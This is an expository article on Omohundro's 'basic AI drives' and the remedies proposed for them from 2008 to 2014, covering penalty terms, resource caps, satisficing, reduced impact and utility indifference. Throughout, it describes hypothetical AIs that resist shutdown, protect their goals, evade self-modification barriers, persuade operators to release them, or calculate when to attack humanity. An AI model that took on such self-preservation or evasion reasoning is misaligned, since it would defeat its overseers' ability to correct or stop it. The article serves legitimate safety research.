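# Remedies proposed for harmful AI drives, 2008–2014, and the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

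## The drives argument and what a remedy had to do

The "basic AI drives" are tendencies that Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving software, predicted in 2007 and 2008 for any sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system with a goal. He argued that such a system will try to stay in operation, keep its goal from changing, gather resources and improve itself, whether or not anyone designed it to, because all of these help with almost any goal. Up to 2014, he and his respondents proposed various countermeasures. Some would change the system's goals, while others relied on laws among AI systems or on mathematical proof that a program stays within limits. Omohundro's own plan, the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, would use early safe systems to help build later, more powerful ones.

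### Utility functions and expected utility

The argument's model of a goal-seeking system comes from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number representing how much the system prefers it. Even a machine with modest tasks needs something like this. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gave the example of a robot that plays both chess and checkers. Each time it acts, it has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function specifies how much each game counts.

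Actions have uncertain results, so the system ranks them by expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and it can enter one of two tournaments. The first would bring 10 wins for certain. The second would bring either 30 wins or none, with equal probability. The expected utilities are 10 and 15, so the robot enters the second.

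On the slides for a conference talk in 2011, Omohundro wrote the rule out for a system that receives sensations $S_1,\ldots,S_N$ and takes actions $A_1,\ldots,A_N$ over $N$ steps. In a more compact notation than his, let $S_{1:N}$ stand for the sensations from step 1 to step $N$, and likewise for actions, and let $a$ be any action open to the system at step $t$. The rational action at that step is then

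$$A_t^R=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_{S_{t+1:N}}U(S_{1:N})\,P\big(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:t-1},\,a,\,A^R_{t+1:N}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the utility function, which scores a whole history of sensations. $P$ is the probability of that history given the actions, so it represents the system's beliefs about how the world responds. The sum covers every future still possible at step $t$, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest sum. Because the formula represents goals and beliefs separately, a system can learn a great deal about the world without changing its goals. The superscript $R$ on later actions means that the system evaluates its current action assuming that it will keep choosing by the same rule.

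No computer can follow the formula exactly in a realistic setting, because the number of computing steps grows as $N S^N A^N$, where $S$ and $A$ now stand for the number of possible sensations and actions. With ten of each and only twenty time steps, that is about $2\times10^{41}$. Omohundro therefore treated real machines as approximations, limited programs that a designer or an evolutionary process has shaped for some purpose. In *Rationally-Shaped Minds* (Omohundro, 2011), he claimed that in many regimes such programs show the same drives as perfectly rational ones. In an interview that year, he said he expected the drives to emerge quickly "even in very sub-optimal designs".

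Few AI systems closely resemble this formula, but Omohundro argued that self-improvement would push them towards it. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without improving his position. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself has reason to find and remove all inconsistencies that waste resources in this way. One can doubt that all systems would converge on the formula, but the remedies do not depend on that claim, since they address systems that already choose roughly as the formula prescribes.

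### The chess robot

Omohundro's recurring example is a chess-playing robot. On the 2011 slides, its utility function consists only of the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats.

Suppose the robot expects that, if it keeps running, it will beat another 1,000 opponents with an average rating of 2,000, for a total of 2,000,000 points. A technician plans to unplug it after the current game, which it is about to win for 2,000 points. If it abandons the game to try to block him, it has a 1% chance of success. The attempt is worth 20,000 points on average, ten times as much as the game, so the robot makes it, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. Omohundro (2013) added in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the robot predicts the technician will keep trying, stopping him permanently scores even higher, because the function gives no negative weight to murder. In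 *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic and explained it to his friends.

The same reasoning leads the robot to protect its goal. If someone proposes changing its utility function to value checkers as well, the robot evaluates the change with its current function. A future self that divides its time between two games would win less chess, so the robot resists the change. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro allowed three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to its own stored form, such as an obscure function that rewards the system for having a zero stored in its place. Second, the function might take up so much memory that the system benefits from deleting unused parts. Third, a system in a conflict might add a desire to retaliate even to its own detriment, and reveal that desire to deter attackers, a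 case he credited to Carl Shulman. In his 2013 post, he added systems under duress, which may accept a partial change of goals to avoid something worse, such as destruction.

The same reasoning leads the robot to seek resources. More computing power means better chess, and money buys chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Copies of itself could play more games, and better algorithms would win more of them. Very little of this depends on the goal being chess, since almost every goal requires space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). A utility function that includes only the goal gives no weight to whoever currently holds these resources.

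The main objection in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) is that a chess program on a laptop does none of this. According to the paper, the program's goal has meaning only within the search space of board positions for which its designers defined it, so no amount of computing power could lead it to strategies in the outside world. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs. It also identifies an assumption already on Omohundro's 2011 slides, that utility is a function on the environment. The slides list four theorems, without proofs, that depend on this assumption: rational systems won't change their utility functions, will resist changes to them, will resist shutdown and will seek more resources. The theorems also assume that the mind stands outside the environment, that self-modification reduces utility, and that actions are effective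 and have a cost. A robot that scores board positions has no reason to protect its power supply, but it would have one if it scored games won in the physical world and its beliefs covered technicians and plugs.

More recent work has spelled out how much the shutdown case takes for granted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it as a comparison between a policy that maintains operation and one that accepts interruption. The system's criterion favours continuing when

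$$V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi_{\rm cont}\mid h)>V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi_{\rm stop}\mid h)$$

where $V$ is the value that the criterion gives a policy $\pi$ within a model $\mathcal{M}$, after a history $h$. The inequality can fail. The task may be complete, another system may be about to take it over, or the criterion may itself favour authorised interruption. Even where it holds, resistance needs actions that can actually affect the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) goes further and finds that the general usefulness of self-preservation does little to show that shutdown will be catastrophically difficult until someone supplies and defends stronger premises.

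The chess robot meets those premises because it is defined to have a single open-ended goal, no competing values and a good model of its surroundings. The argument is therefore strong for the robot and much weaker for any particular trained system. The robot is the relevant case for the history of the remedies, because Omohundro and his respondents mostly designed their countermeasures for agents of that kind. Each way the inequality can fail is also something a designer could try to bring about.

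### Tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted"

The main paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), defines drives in its abstract as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This differs from the usage in psychology, where a drive is an aroused state caused by a bodily imbalance. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of filling out income tax forms every year, which is a drive in Omohundro's sense even though people feel no urge to do it.

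The definition thus includes a condition, which called for remedies from the start. Omohundro (2008) repeats the condition in the introduction, writing that the chess robot will resist shutdown, copy itself and take resources "without special precautions". Omohundro later recalled that he had expected his audiences to accept the problem and turn to designing safe systems, but some people stood up red in the face to dispute it.

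In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the first public version of the drives argument, Omohundro said that a system need not follow a drive if an explicit top-level goal contradicts it, but that holding back has an economic cost. A game-playing robot that doesn't rob a bank, for example, has less computing power than it could have had. Systems will accept that cost only if they have "an explicit payoff" for doing so. A remedy therefore has to supply that payoff or remove the option of following the drive.

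In the 2008 talk, Omohundro considered using operating-system barriers to keep a system from accessing its own machine code. He said that if self-modification serves the system's goals, the system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. He expected that building in a revulsion against changing its own code would also fail. The system might build a second agent to run the modified computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of its program and make all its changes there. He called trying to stop self-improvement by such means hopeless, and preferred to accept it and work on what the improving system would value.

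Any remedy proposed afterwards therefore has to keep working against a system that searches for ways around it and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. It also has to leave the system useful, since a robot that never acts would satisfy any list of prohibitions.

### The texts from 2007 to 2014

Omohundro outlined the first remedies in his Summit talk in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. He said designers could give systems goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he warned that the pressure to acquire more would remain. He also said they should choose the utility function with great care, because a system could act like the genie in stories who grants exactly what the wisher asked for. He compared the task to drafting the American Constitution, in which the founders first decided what rights they wanted and then needed a mechanism, the balance of powers, to secure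 them. The accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), identified two points of leverage, the design of the initial systems and the social context in which they operate.

*The Basic AI Drives* went online in November 2007 and appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, with "Utility Engineering" among its keywords. The accompanying talk added that a utility function should refer to what the designer wants to happen in the world. If the chess robot's function instead rewards a high number in an internal register that counts its wins, the robot can raise the number without playing chess. Following this advice prevents the cheating but not the drives, because goals about the world give a robot a reason to avoid being unplugged. A robot with the faulty register might be no safer. Daniel Dewey of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute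 has argued, according to Wikipedia, that a self-rewarding system may still gather energy and space so that nobody can interrupt it.

By 2011 Omohundro had a new company, Omai Systems, and had shifted his emphasis from goals to limits. *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad rather than narrow abilities) proposed starting with intentionally limited systems. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, would guarantee that such a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways. The slides end with a staged roadmap in which each system helps to design the next.

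His 2012 book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, named the roadmap "Safe-AI Scaffolding" and described a hybrid design. The system still searches for good actions, but it also has preprogrammed actions that provably meet the safety constraints, such as turning itself off when anything unexpected happens. The chapter also called for precise laws that other intelligent systems could enforce once people could no longer control such machines directly.

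That December Omohundro gave a keynote at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a preprint with almost the same title, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013), came out on 26 February 2013. Omohundro began its abstract by arguing that military and economic competition was already driving the development of autonomous systems, and that existing computing infrastructure would be vulnerable to any that had unconstrained drives. The paper therefore covers how to stop harmful systems built by others as well as how to design safe ones. The journal version (Omohundro, 2014), published under the same title on 3 July 2014, kept the same programme.

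### Three kinds of control

One of the 2011 slides sorts controls under three headings. "External forces" covers social contracts, monitoring, policing, and sandboxing (running a program in a sealed environment). "Internal constraints" covers provable safety and security properties and hardware restrictions. "Internal preferences" covers the choice of utility function and arrangements for a system to take its preferences from an outside source.

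Internal preferences, internal constraints and external forces each affect a different part of the formula for rational action. Internal preferences change $U$, the scores. Internal constraints shorten the list of actions the system can choose from. External forces leave both unchanged but alter what follows from an action, which the system registers in $P$. For the chess robot, a different utility function would give bank robbery a low score in its own right. A constraint would prevent the robot's program from issuing the commands that a robbery requires. If other machines guarded the bank and reliably caught robbers, robbery would lead to fewer games of chess than honest play.

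Penalty terms, utility functions that allow shutdown and utility functions that encode human values are internal preferences. Proofs that a system stays within set limits are internal constraints, and laws that AI systems enforce on one another are external forces. Some remedies can take more than one form. For example, a cap on energy use is a preference if the robot loses points for exceeding it, and a constraint if the hardware cuts the power at the cap.

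The choice matters because the three fail in different ways. External forces leave the motive in place and work only while the guards can match the system. When asked about sandboxing in 2011, Omohundro cited informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and, in several cases, persuaded people to let him out even though it cost them money. Constraints also leave the motive in place, and a proof about a machine is only as good as the mathematical description of that machine. Of the three, only a change of preferences can remove the motive, but it is also the hardest to correct after a mistake, because a system has the same reason to protect a slightly wrong utility function as the right one.

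## Penalties and limits written into the utility function

A penalty term is a part of a utility function that lowers the score of outcomes containing a named harmful behaviour. If $U$ scores an outcome $x$ for chess, a designer who wants to discourage a behaviour $B$ can replace it with

$$U'(x)=U(x)-c\,\mathbf{1}_B(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B(x)$ is 1 if the outcome contains the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the size of the penalty. The rest of the function stays as it was, so the robot has the same uses for money, electricity and computing power as before.

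### The cash machine

In a 2012 example, Omohundro imagined that the chess robot robs people at cash machines to pay for its chess. Its designer adds a term that gives a low score to being within 10 feet of a cash machine, an effect Omohundro compared to "revulsion". The robot stays away from the machines as long as this penalty outweighs what it gains from robbery. But it still has a use for money, so it robs people 10 feet from the machines instead.

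The designer then gives the robot the value that stealing money is wrong. It steals something else, or finds a way to get money from people that doesn't count as stealing. The designer adds that taking things by force is wrong, and the robot hires other people to act for it. Omohundro thought the sequence could go on indefinitely.

To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose that each option has the value in the second column, measured in chess points, and that each new penalty subtracts 150 points. Hiring a thief is worth less than robbing in person because the thief takes a share.

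| Option | No penalty | Penalty for being near the machine | Penalty for stealing money added | Penalty for force added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob people at the machine | **100** | −50 | −200 | −350 |
| Rob people from 11 feet | 90 | **90** | −60 | −210 |
| Take goods by force | 80 | 80 | **80** | −70 |
| Hire a thief | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** |
| Win prize money | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The robot picks the option with the highest number in each column. After three penalties, its best option is worth only 30 points less than at the start, and that option is still a crime. It will choose prize money only when the designer has penalised every dishonest option worth more than 20 points, including those the designer hasn't thought of.

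A bigger penalty doesn't help with this. The robot moves away from the machine as soon as the penalty exceeds the 10 extra points it gets for robbing people there instead of from 11 feet, so a penalty of 11 would have worked as well as 150. The size of the penalty matters when the stakes vary. If somebody withdraws a sum worth 300 points and the robot can get it only at the machine, the robbery is still worth 150 points after the penalty, so the robot goes back.

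The designer might therefore choose an enormous penalty, say a million points. But if the walk to a tournament carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing an unnoticed cash machine, the expected penalty is 1,000 points, far more than the 20 points of prize money, so the robot stays at home. The robot also has a reason to remove cash machines from its route if it can, because the utility function penalises being near a machine and gives no value to the machine itself.

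Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a general result about how much an agent must care before it holds back. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region. Let $u$ be the best total the agent can reach in all other regions without using any outside resources. Let $v$ be a total it could reach there with resources from region $i$, which it can extract by a method that pays back whatever it uses. Finally, let $\Delta u_i$ be the gap between the agent's highest and lowest scores for region $i$ itself. If

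$$v>u+\Delta u_i$$

then every optimal strategy extracts resources from region $i$. With $u=50$ and $v=120$, an agent that cares about the region by at most 60 points will still exploit it. At 80 points the theorem no longer forces that result, although it doesn't guarantee restraint either.

An agent that values a region can still destroy what people like about it. In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or use a unit to flip one, and it scores points for bits set to 1. It burns nearly everything in a region it gives no weight, provided there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere. In a region it values, it sets bits to 1 and burns the rest, leaving at most a single 0. People who lived in a region and liked its original pattern would lose that pattern whether or not the agent valued the region. To protect them, the utility function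 would have to give a high score to the pattern they wanted.

### Barriers to self-improvement

The robot's response to the cash-machine penalties is the same kind of substitution that Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) for attempts to stop a system from improving itself. If the software environment doesn't let a program modify its machine code, the program may find a way to alter that environment. If it can't do so through software, it may persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. Omohundro expected an arms race between measures and countermeasures.

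The talk describes two ways around an internal revulsion, a second agent and an interpreted layer. The paper adds calling on external "assistants" for certain computations and hiring outside agencies. An interpreted layer is a program that reads instructions and carries them out. The robot can write its new chess algorithm as instructions for this layer without changing the code that the penalty protects. Suppose a direct rewrite would bring 500 extra wins, while the layer brings 400 because it is slower. The penalty then leaves the robot with 100 fewer wins but doesn't prevent the improvement.

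The paper also has a qualification that the talk lacked. Omohundro wrote that internal restrictions fail "unless they are formulated extremely carefully". It is hard to say what would be careful enough. A ban on changes to machine code is too narrow, for the reasons just given. A ban on anything that improves the robot's future play would also prohibit studying an opening or asking a tutor for advice, so the robot could no longer learn.

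There may be less pressure to get around such restrictions than Omohundro assumed. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own improvement would produce. He applies well-known arguments about why people should fear advanced AI to an AI considering an upgrade. Omohundro noticed part of this in 2008, when he wrote that a modification that subtly changed a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for its entire future. He concluded only that the system would study itself closely before making changes.

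Salib's argument would also give a system reason to avoid several of the workarounds, since a separately built assistant could be as dangerous to its maker as an upgraded self. He allows that some systems might be able to improve themselves but not to recognise the risk, and that others might solve the alignment problem (making a more capable system keep the intended goals) and then improve safely. The argument is theoretical, as Omohundro's was. It is also of little use to a designer, because a system that avoids improving itself only because it can't yet trust its successors will start once it can trust them.

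### Resource caps

Penalties leave the desire for resources in place, so a designer might try to limit the desire itself. Omohundro attempted this in 2007 by suggesting goals with built-in resource limits. If the chess robot's wins count only on days when it has used no more than 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, it has no reason to steal more for its own circuits, because exceeding the limit brings no benefit.

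A chess robot with a cap on its energy use can rent a server and let the server's owner use the electricity. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover all energy anyone uses because of the robot, which is much harder to trace than reading a meter. The cap also makes efficiency, which Omohundro had listed as one of the drives, more useful to the robot. When energy is fixed, better algorithms are the main way to get more chess from each kilowatt-hour, so the cap gives the robot a stronger reason to improve itself.

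Limiting a goal to a small area leaves a similar gap. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considered a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reasons to collect resources from the rest of the universe, which it could use to build stronger defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways of arranging it. Each addition might be worth very little, but could also take very few resources to obtain. Bostrom pointed out that an agent able to build self-replicating spacecraft would only have to supply the resources for one successful probe, which would then multiply without using any more of the agent's own.

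### Modest targets

A more direct limit is a bounded utility function, one with a maximum score. The simplest version gives 1 if the agent has made its target number of paperclips and 0 otherwise. Making more adds nothing, so one might expect the agent to stop there.

In 2012, Bostrom gave the counterexample of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that all of them met the specification. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he made the same argument about a target of one million. A reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting again always has a higher expected utility than halting. The agent may therefore turn more and more of its surroundings into equipment for checking, a danger Bostrom called "infrastructure profusion".

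Suppose that after making the paperclips the agent is 99% certain of success, and that each recount finds and corrects 90% of the remaining errors. Its expected utility rises from 0.99 to 0.999, then to 0.9999 and 0.99999. Each gain is a tenth of the one before but never reaches zero, so an agent with no other use for its time will keep counting.

The argument assumes that recounting carries no penalty. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that the agent could seek unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost". If each recount reduces utility by 0.0005, the agent makes two recounts and then stops, because a third would gain only 0.00009. A small penalty for effort therefore works well in this example. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent might use, including other people's property and the labour of machines it has built, so it has the same difficulty as the energy cap.

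A deadline also helps. If the utility function scores only the number of paperclips that exist at noon today, nothing the agent does after noon can change the result. It may still seek more resources in the morning, but it has only a few hours to get and use them. An instruction to deliver "as soon as possible" is weaker, because an agent could deliver quickly and then spend centuries confirming that it had. An agent that has to produce a new batch every year also has a reason not to fight over this year's count, since losing would threaten the later batches.

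Bounded utility has a further advantage that the recounting examples hide. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. For such a system, the decision depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of an attack that might fail. Let $C$ be the value of cooperation, $W$ the value of winning, $L$ the value of losing and $p$ the chance of victory. Attacking is better only if

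$$p>\frac{C-L}{W-L}$$

Shulman proposed that if robustly safe AI systems turn out to be infeasible, developers should build ones whose goals are easy to satisfy. Such a system might value cooperation at 95, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so it would attack only if its chance of winning were above 95%. An ambitious system that values cooperation at 10, victory at 1,000 and defeat at 0 would attack if its chance were above 1%.

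The same calculation applies to the agent with a million paperclips. If it is 99.99% certain that it has met its target, seizing a power station to run more checks can add at most 0.0001 to its expected utility. If there is a 1% chance that people respond by destroying the paperclips, the expected loss is about 0.01, a hundred times as much, so the agent leaves the power station alone. A modest target is therefore fairly good protection against a system that might lose a conflict, but poor protection against one that can take what it likes at almost no risk, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

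### Satisficing

Another way to make an agent stop is to change its decision rule rather than its utility function. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the suggestion to Herbert Simon in 1956.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold for expected utility is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent maximising an unbounded utility would go on to build more, and one maximising a bounded utility would count the ten again. The satisficer does neither, because its expected utility has already reached the threshold.

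Armstrong doubted that a satisficer able to modify itself would remain one, because turning into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the related objection that an agent can reliably satisfice by building a powerful sub-agent to pursue the goal.

With a threshold of 9 paperclips, a satisficer would accept any of three plans: bending the wire by hand, with an expected result of 9.2 paperclips; ordering from a factory, with 9.8; or building a machine that maximises paperclips, with billions. The satisficing rule doesn't favour the dangerous third plan, as a maximising rule would, but it doesn't exclude it either. The agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans, which is set by its search method rather than its values. An agent that starts with short, familiar plans would probably bend the wire. "Want" in Armstrong's title is therefore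 a little strong for the simplest satisficers, but his objection still shows that a threshold alone doesn't guarantee safety.

### Reduced impact

Bostrom's argument about the million paperclips had an exception for goals that penalise strategies with "excessively wide-ranging impacts on the world". Armstrong had been trying for some time to define such a penalty, an idea he called "reduced impact" and Bostrom called "domesticity". In the later write-up, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) tried to define low impact in general terms, so that the designer would not have to list any harms. The aim was to keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if somebody gave it a simple or dangerous goal.

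In outline, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U]-\mu\,D\big(P(S\mid X),\,P(S\mid \neg X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, $\neg X$ is the event that it isn't, and $S$ is the state of the world at some later date. $D$ measures the difference between the two predictions of $S$, and $\mu$ is the weight given to that difference.

Such a penalty handles the cash machine much better than the list of prohibitions did. A robbery leaves traces in the world, and so raises $D$, whether the robot stands at the machine, stands 11 feet from it, or hires a thief. A rented server also raises $D$, as does an interpreted layer that makes the robot powerful enough to matter.

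In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong explained the measure in terms of information. Knowing that a reduced-impact AI exists would do little to help an observer predict how the world will turn out, so elections and other ordinary events would still matter. By contrast, once a powerful AI is determined to fill the universe with smiley faces, it makes no difference who the next president of the United States is. An observer who knows the AI's goal can predict the outcome, just as someone playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can't predict its moves but knows it will win.

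One difficulty is deciding which differences count. Switching on any machine moves air molecules and slightly warms a room, and small disturbances can grow until the weather is different. If $D$ includes everything, no action is low-impact. If it includes only important things, somebody has to list them, and a harm missing from the list goes unpenalised. This approach still depends on a list, but it improves on listing ways to misbehave, because a list of important quantities (population, temperature, the amount of money in each account) is likely to be shorter.

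The agent can also reduce $D$ in unwelcome ways. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI*, another of Armstrong's posts, noted that if the comparison takes place after 50 years, a sufficiently advanced AI could "run amok for 49 years" and spend the last one putting everything back. The commenter suggested a second comparison at 60 years, reasoning that the AI couldn't easily arrange effects that stayed hidden in both. The penalty also gives a robot that has robbed somebody a reason to conceal the robbery, because its measured impact is lower if nobody finds out.

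The last problem is that useful tasks have effects. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagines a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it. Saving the planet would have an enormous impact, so an AI that minimised all change would do nothing to help. The design has to permit the intended effect and penalise every other one, hence the post's subtitle, "no back channels". Armstrong said the approach was still incomplete. His earlier *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) used a deliberately unrealistic set-up in which an explosion would destroy any paperclip the AI built. The explosion appears to provide much of the safety, so it is hard to tell how much the impact measure contributes.

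### When a penalty works

A penalty works if the best remaining option is acceptable. In the table, a penalty for approaching cash machines failed because robbery from 11 feet was still worth 90 points. If the robot's only sources of money were the machine and prizes, the same penalty would have led it to choose prizes, which were worth 20 points, over the machine, at −50. The designer could also raise the value of prize money. If it were worth 95 points, the robot would give up all the crimes in the table after a single penalty.

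The number of options a system has depends partly on its abilities. A robot that can't hire anyone or write an interpreted layer needs no penalties for doing so. Good behaviour under a penalty is therefore weak evidence about a more capable version of the same system, which may find options that its predecessor missed. Omohundro noted the opposite problem, that a system with limited abilities may give full weight to a constraint in its utility function and still break it because it isn't smart enough to find the actions that comply.

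He concluded from the cash-machine example that it is much easier to describe the behaviour we want than to anticipate all the behaviour we don't want. If a designer leaves something off a list of prohibitions, the robot may do it, whereas an omission from a list of permitted actions stops the robot from doing something useful, which somebody will probably notice and fix.

Lists of actions have this advantage, but descriptions of desired results do not. "Win chess games" describes a result the designer wants, and that goal sent the robot to the cash machine. A safer description would list what the robot may do: move pieces on one board, enter tournaments its owner has approved, and draw power from one socket. Omohundro's intentionally limited systems could have such restrictions in their values. He accepted that these systems would be less powerful and couldn't respond creatively to the unexpected.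 For example, a chess robot with this list would stay at the board during a fire unless someone had included leaving the room among its permitted actions.

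## Utility functions that tolerate shutdown

A penalty for resisting shutdown has the same weakness as a penalty for robbing people at cash machines, because the chess robot looks for ways to stay on that the penalty doesn't cover. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that roboticists often answer safety worries with "We can always unplug it!" Utility indifference is meant to make that answer true by correcting the utility function so that the system expects the same score whether or not someone shuts it down or changes its goal. This removes its reason to resist.

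### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it if it turned against people. A very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, this step would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave the detonator alone and the guard could still destroy it.

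In Armstrong's design, the detonator starts a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives almost every time. The correction compares possible worlds with the same history up to the measurement. It shifts the utility of the worlds in which the explosives go off until their average utility equals that of the worlds in which they don't. Designers need to be able to read and alter the utility function, but they don't need to know what the AI would do with it.

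The same idea works for an ordinary off button. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. There is a 50% chance that its owner will press the button, and the robot loses 1 point if it disables the button. The correction adds the 8-point difference to the score for shutting down.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 | 10 − 1 = **9** |
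| With compensation | ½ × 10 + ½ × (2 + 8) = **10** | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The robot disables the button unless it is compensated. The owner doesn't have to give the robot anything, because the 8 points exist only in the robot's calculation.

The compensation has to be about the right size. If the total score for shutting down were 20, leaving the button alone would be worth 15. If the robot could press the button itself by giving up 1 point, it would do so, because that would be worth 19. In this example, any total between 8 and 12 prevents both kinds of interference, but the range narrows as interfering takes fewer points. The compensation also has to change with the robot's expectations. If the robot wins a lottery and now expects 30 points from running, a shutdown score of 10 makes leaving the button alone worth 20 and disabling it worth 29.

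### The formula and the desiderata

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the idea its best-known formal treatment. Yudkowsky and Armstrong were the other two authors, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had announced the paper in October 2014 in *New paper* (2014). They called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though rational agents have reasons not to. For the special case of an off button, they wanted a utility function that meets five desiderata:

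- The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent the press.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the system takes an action $a$, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a final action $b$. If $o$ is the observation, the corrected utility function is

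$$U(a,o,b)=\begin{cases}U_N(a,o,b)&\text{without a press}\\U_S(a,o,b)+f(a)&\text{after a press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

Here $U_N$ is the normal goal, which the programmers may have specified wrongly, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down. The compensating term $f$, which is the 8 points in the example, depends on the system's first action but not its last. After the button is pressed, $f$ therefore adds the same amount to every option, and the system shuts down because $U_S$ ranks that option highest.

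Before the decision to press, the two branches have equal expected utility, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$$

The system therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. A commenter on Armstrong's original post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, had noticed the same thing about the detonator and suggested making the AI believe that the explosion won't happen. Armstrong preferred to change the utility function. He thought it unwise to plant a belief in a developing superintelligence, which could recognise it as planted and would still prefer to survive.

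### Where indifference fails

A system that plans as if its shutdown button will stay unpressed has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's wiring is loose and repairing it would reduce a robot's score for running from 10 points to 9.9, the robot leaves the wire loose. If the wire were worth 0.1 points as scrap, the robot would remove it.

The same reasoning applies to the machines the agent builds. Soares and colleagues described an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including a working shutdown command takes slightly longer, which reduces the value of running from 10 to 9.5. Without the command, the machinery would keep running after the shutdown button was pressed, an outcome to which $U_S$ assigns −100. The compensation then rises to 110, which keeps the total at 10, so the agent chooses the software without the command.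 A larger penalty would not change this choice, because the compensation would rise by the same amount.

Indifference removes the chess robot's reason to copy itself for protection, but the robot still has a reason to make copies because they would win more games. It won't use any resources to make those copies obey the shutdown button. In 2010, Armstrong expected that a self-improving AI would usually replace one indifferent utility function with another, but he warned that this wasn't automatic. For example, the AI might raise the value of defecting in situations that the correction didn't cover.

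The formula also leads to strange gambles. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its off button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so it builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

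An agent of this kind might take wild risks and arrange to be switched off in all but the best cases. If it couldn't reach its own shutdown button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that people would press the button. It could also try to influence programmers who tend to shut it down after good news.

Armstrong's 2010 design avoids the trick with the arm. When a commenter proposed a similar scheme with a lottery, Armstrong replied that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to the quantum measurement. An AI that has lost the lottery has lost it in both sets of worlds, so the compensation is small. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended indifference to agents that learn their values from people and would otherwise have reason to manipulate what they are taught. According to Soares and colleagues, this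 version avoids the problem with successors but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which leads them to take bad gambles.

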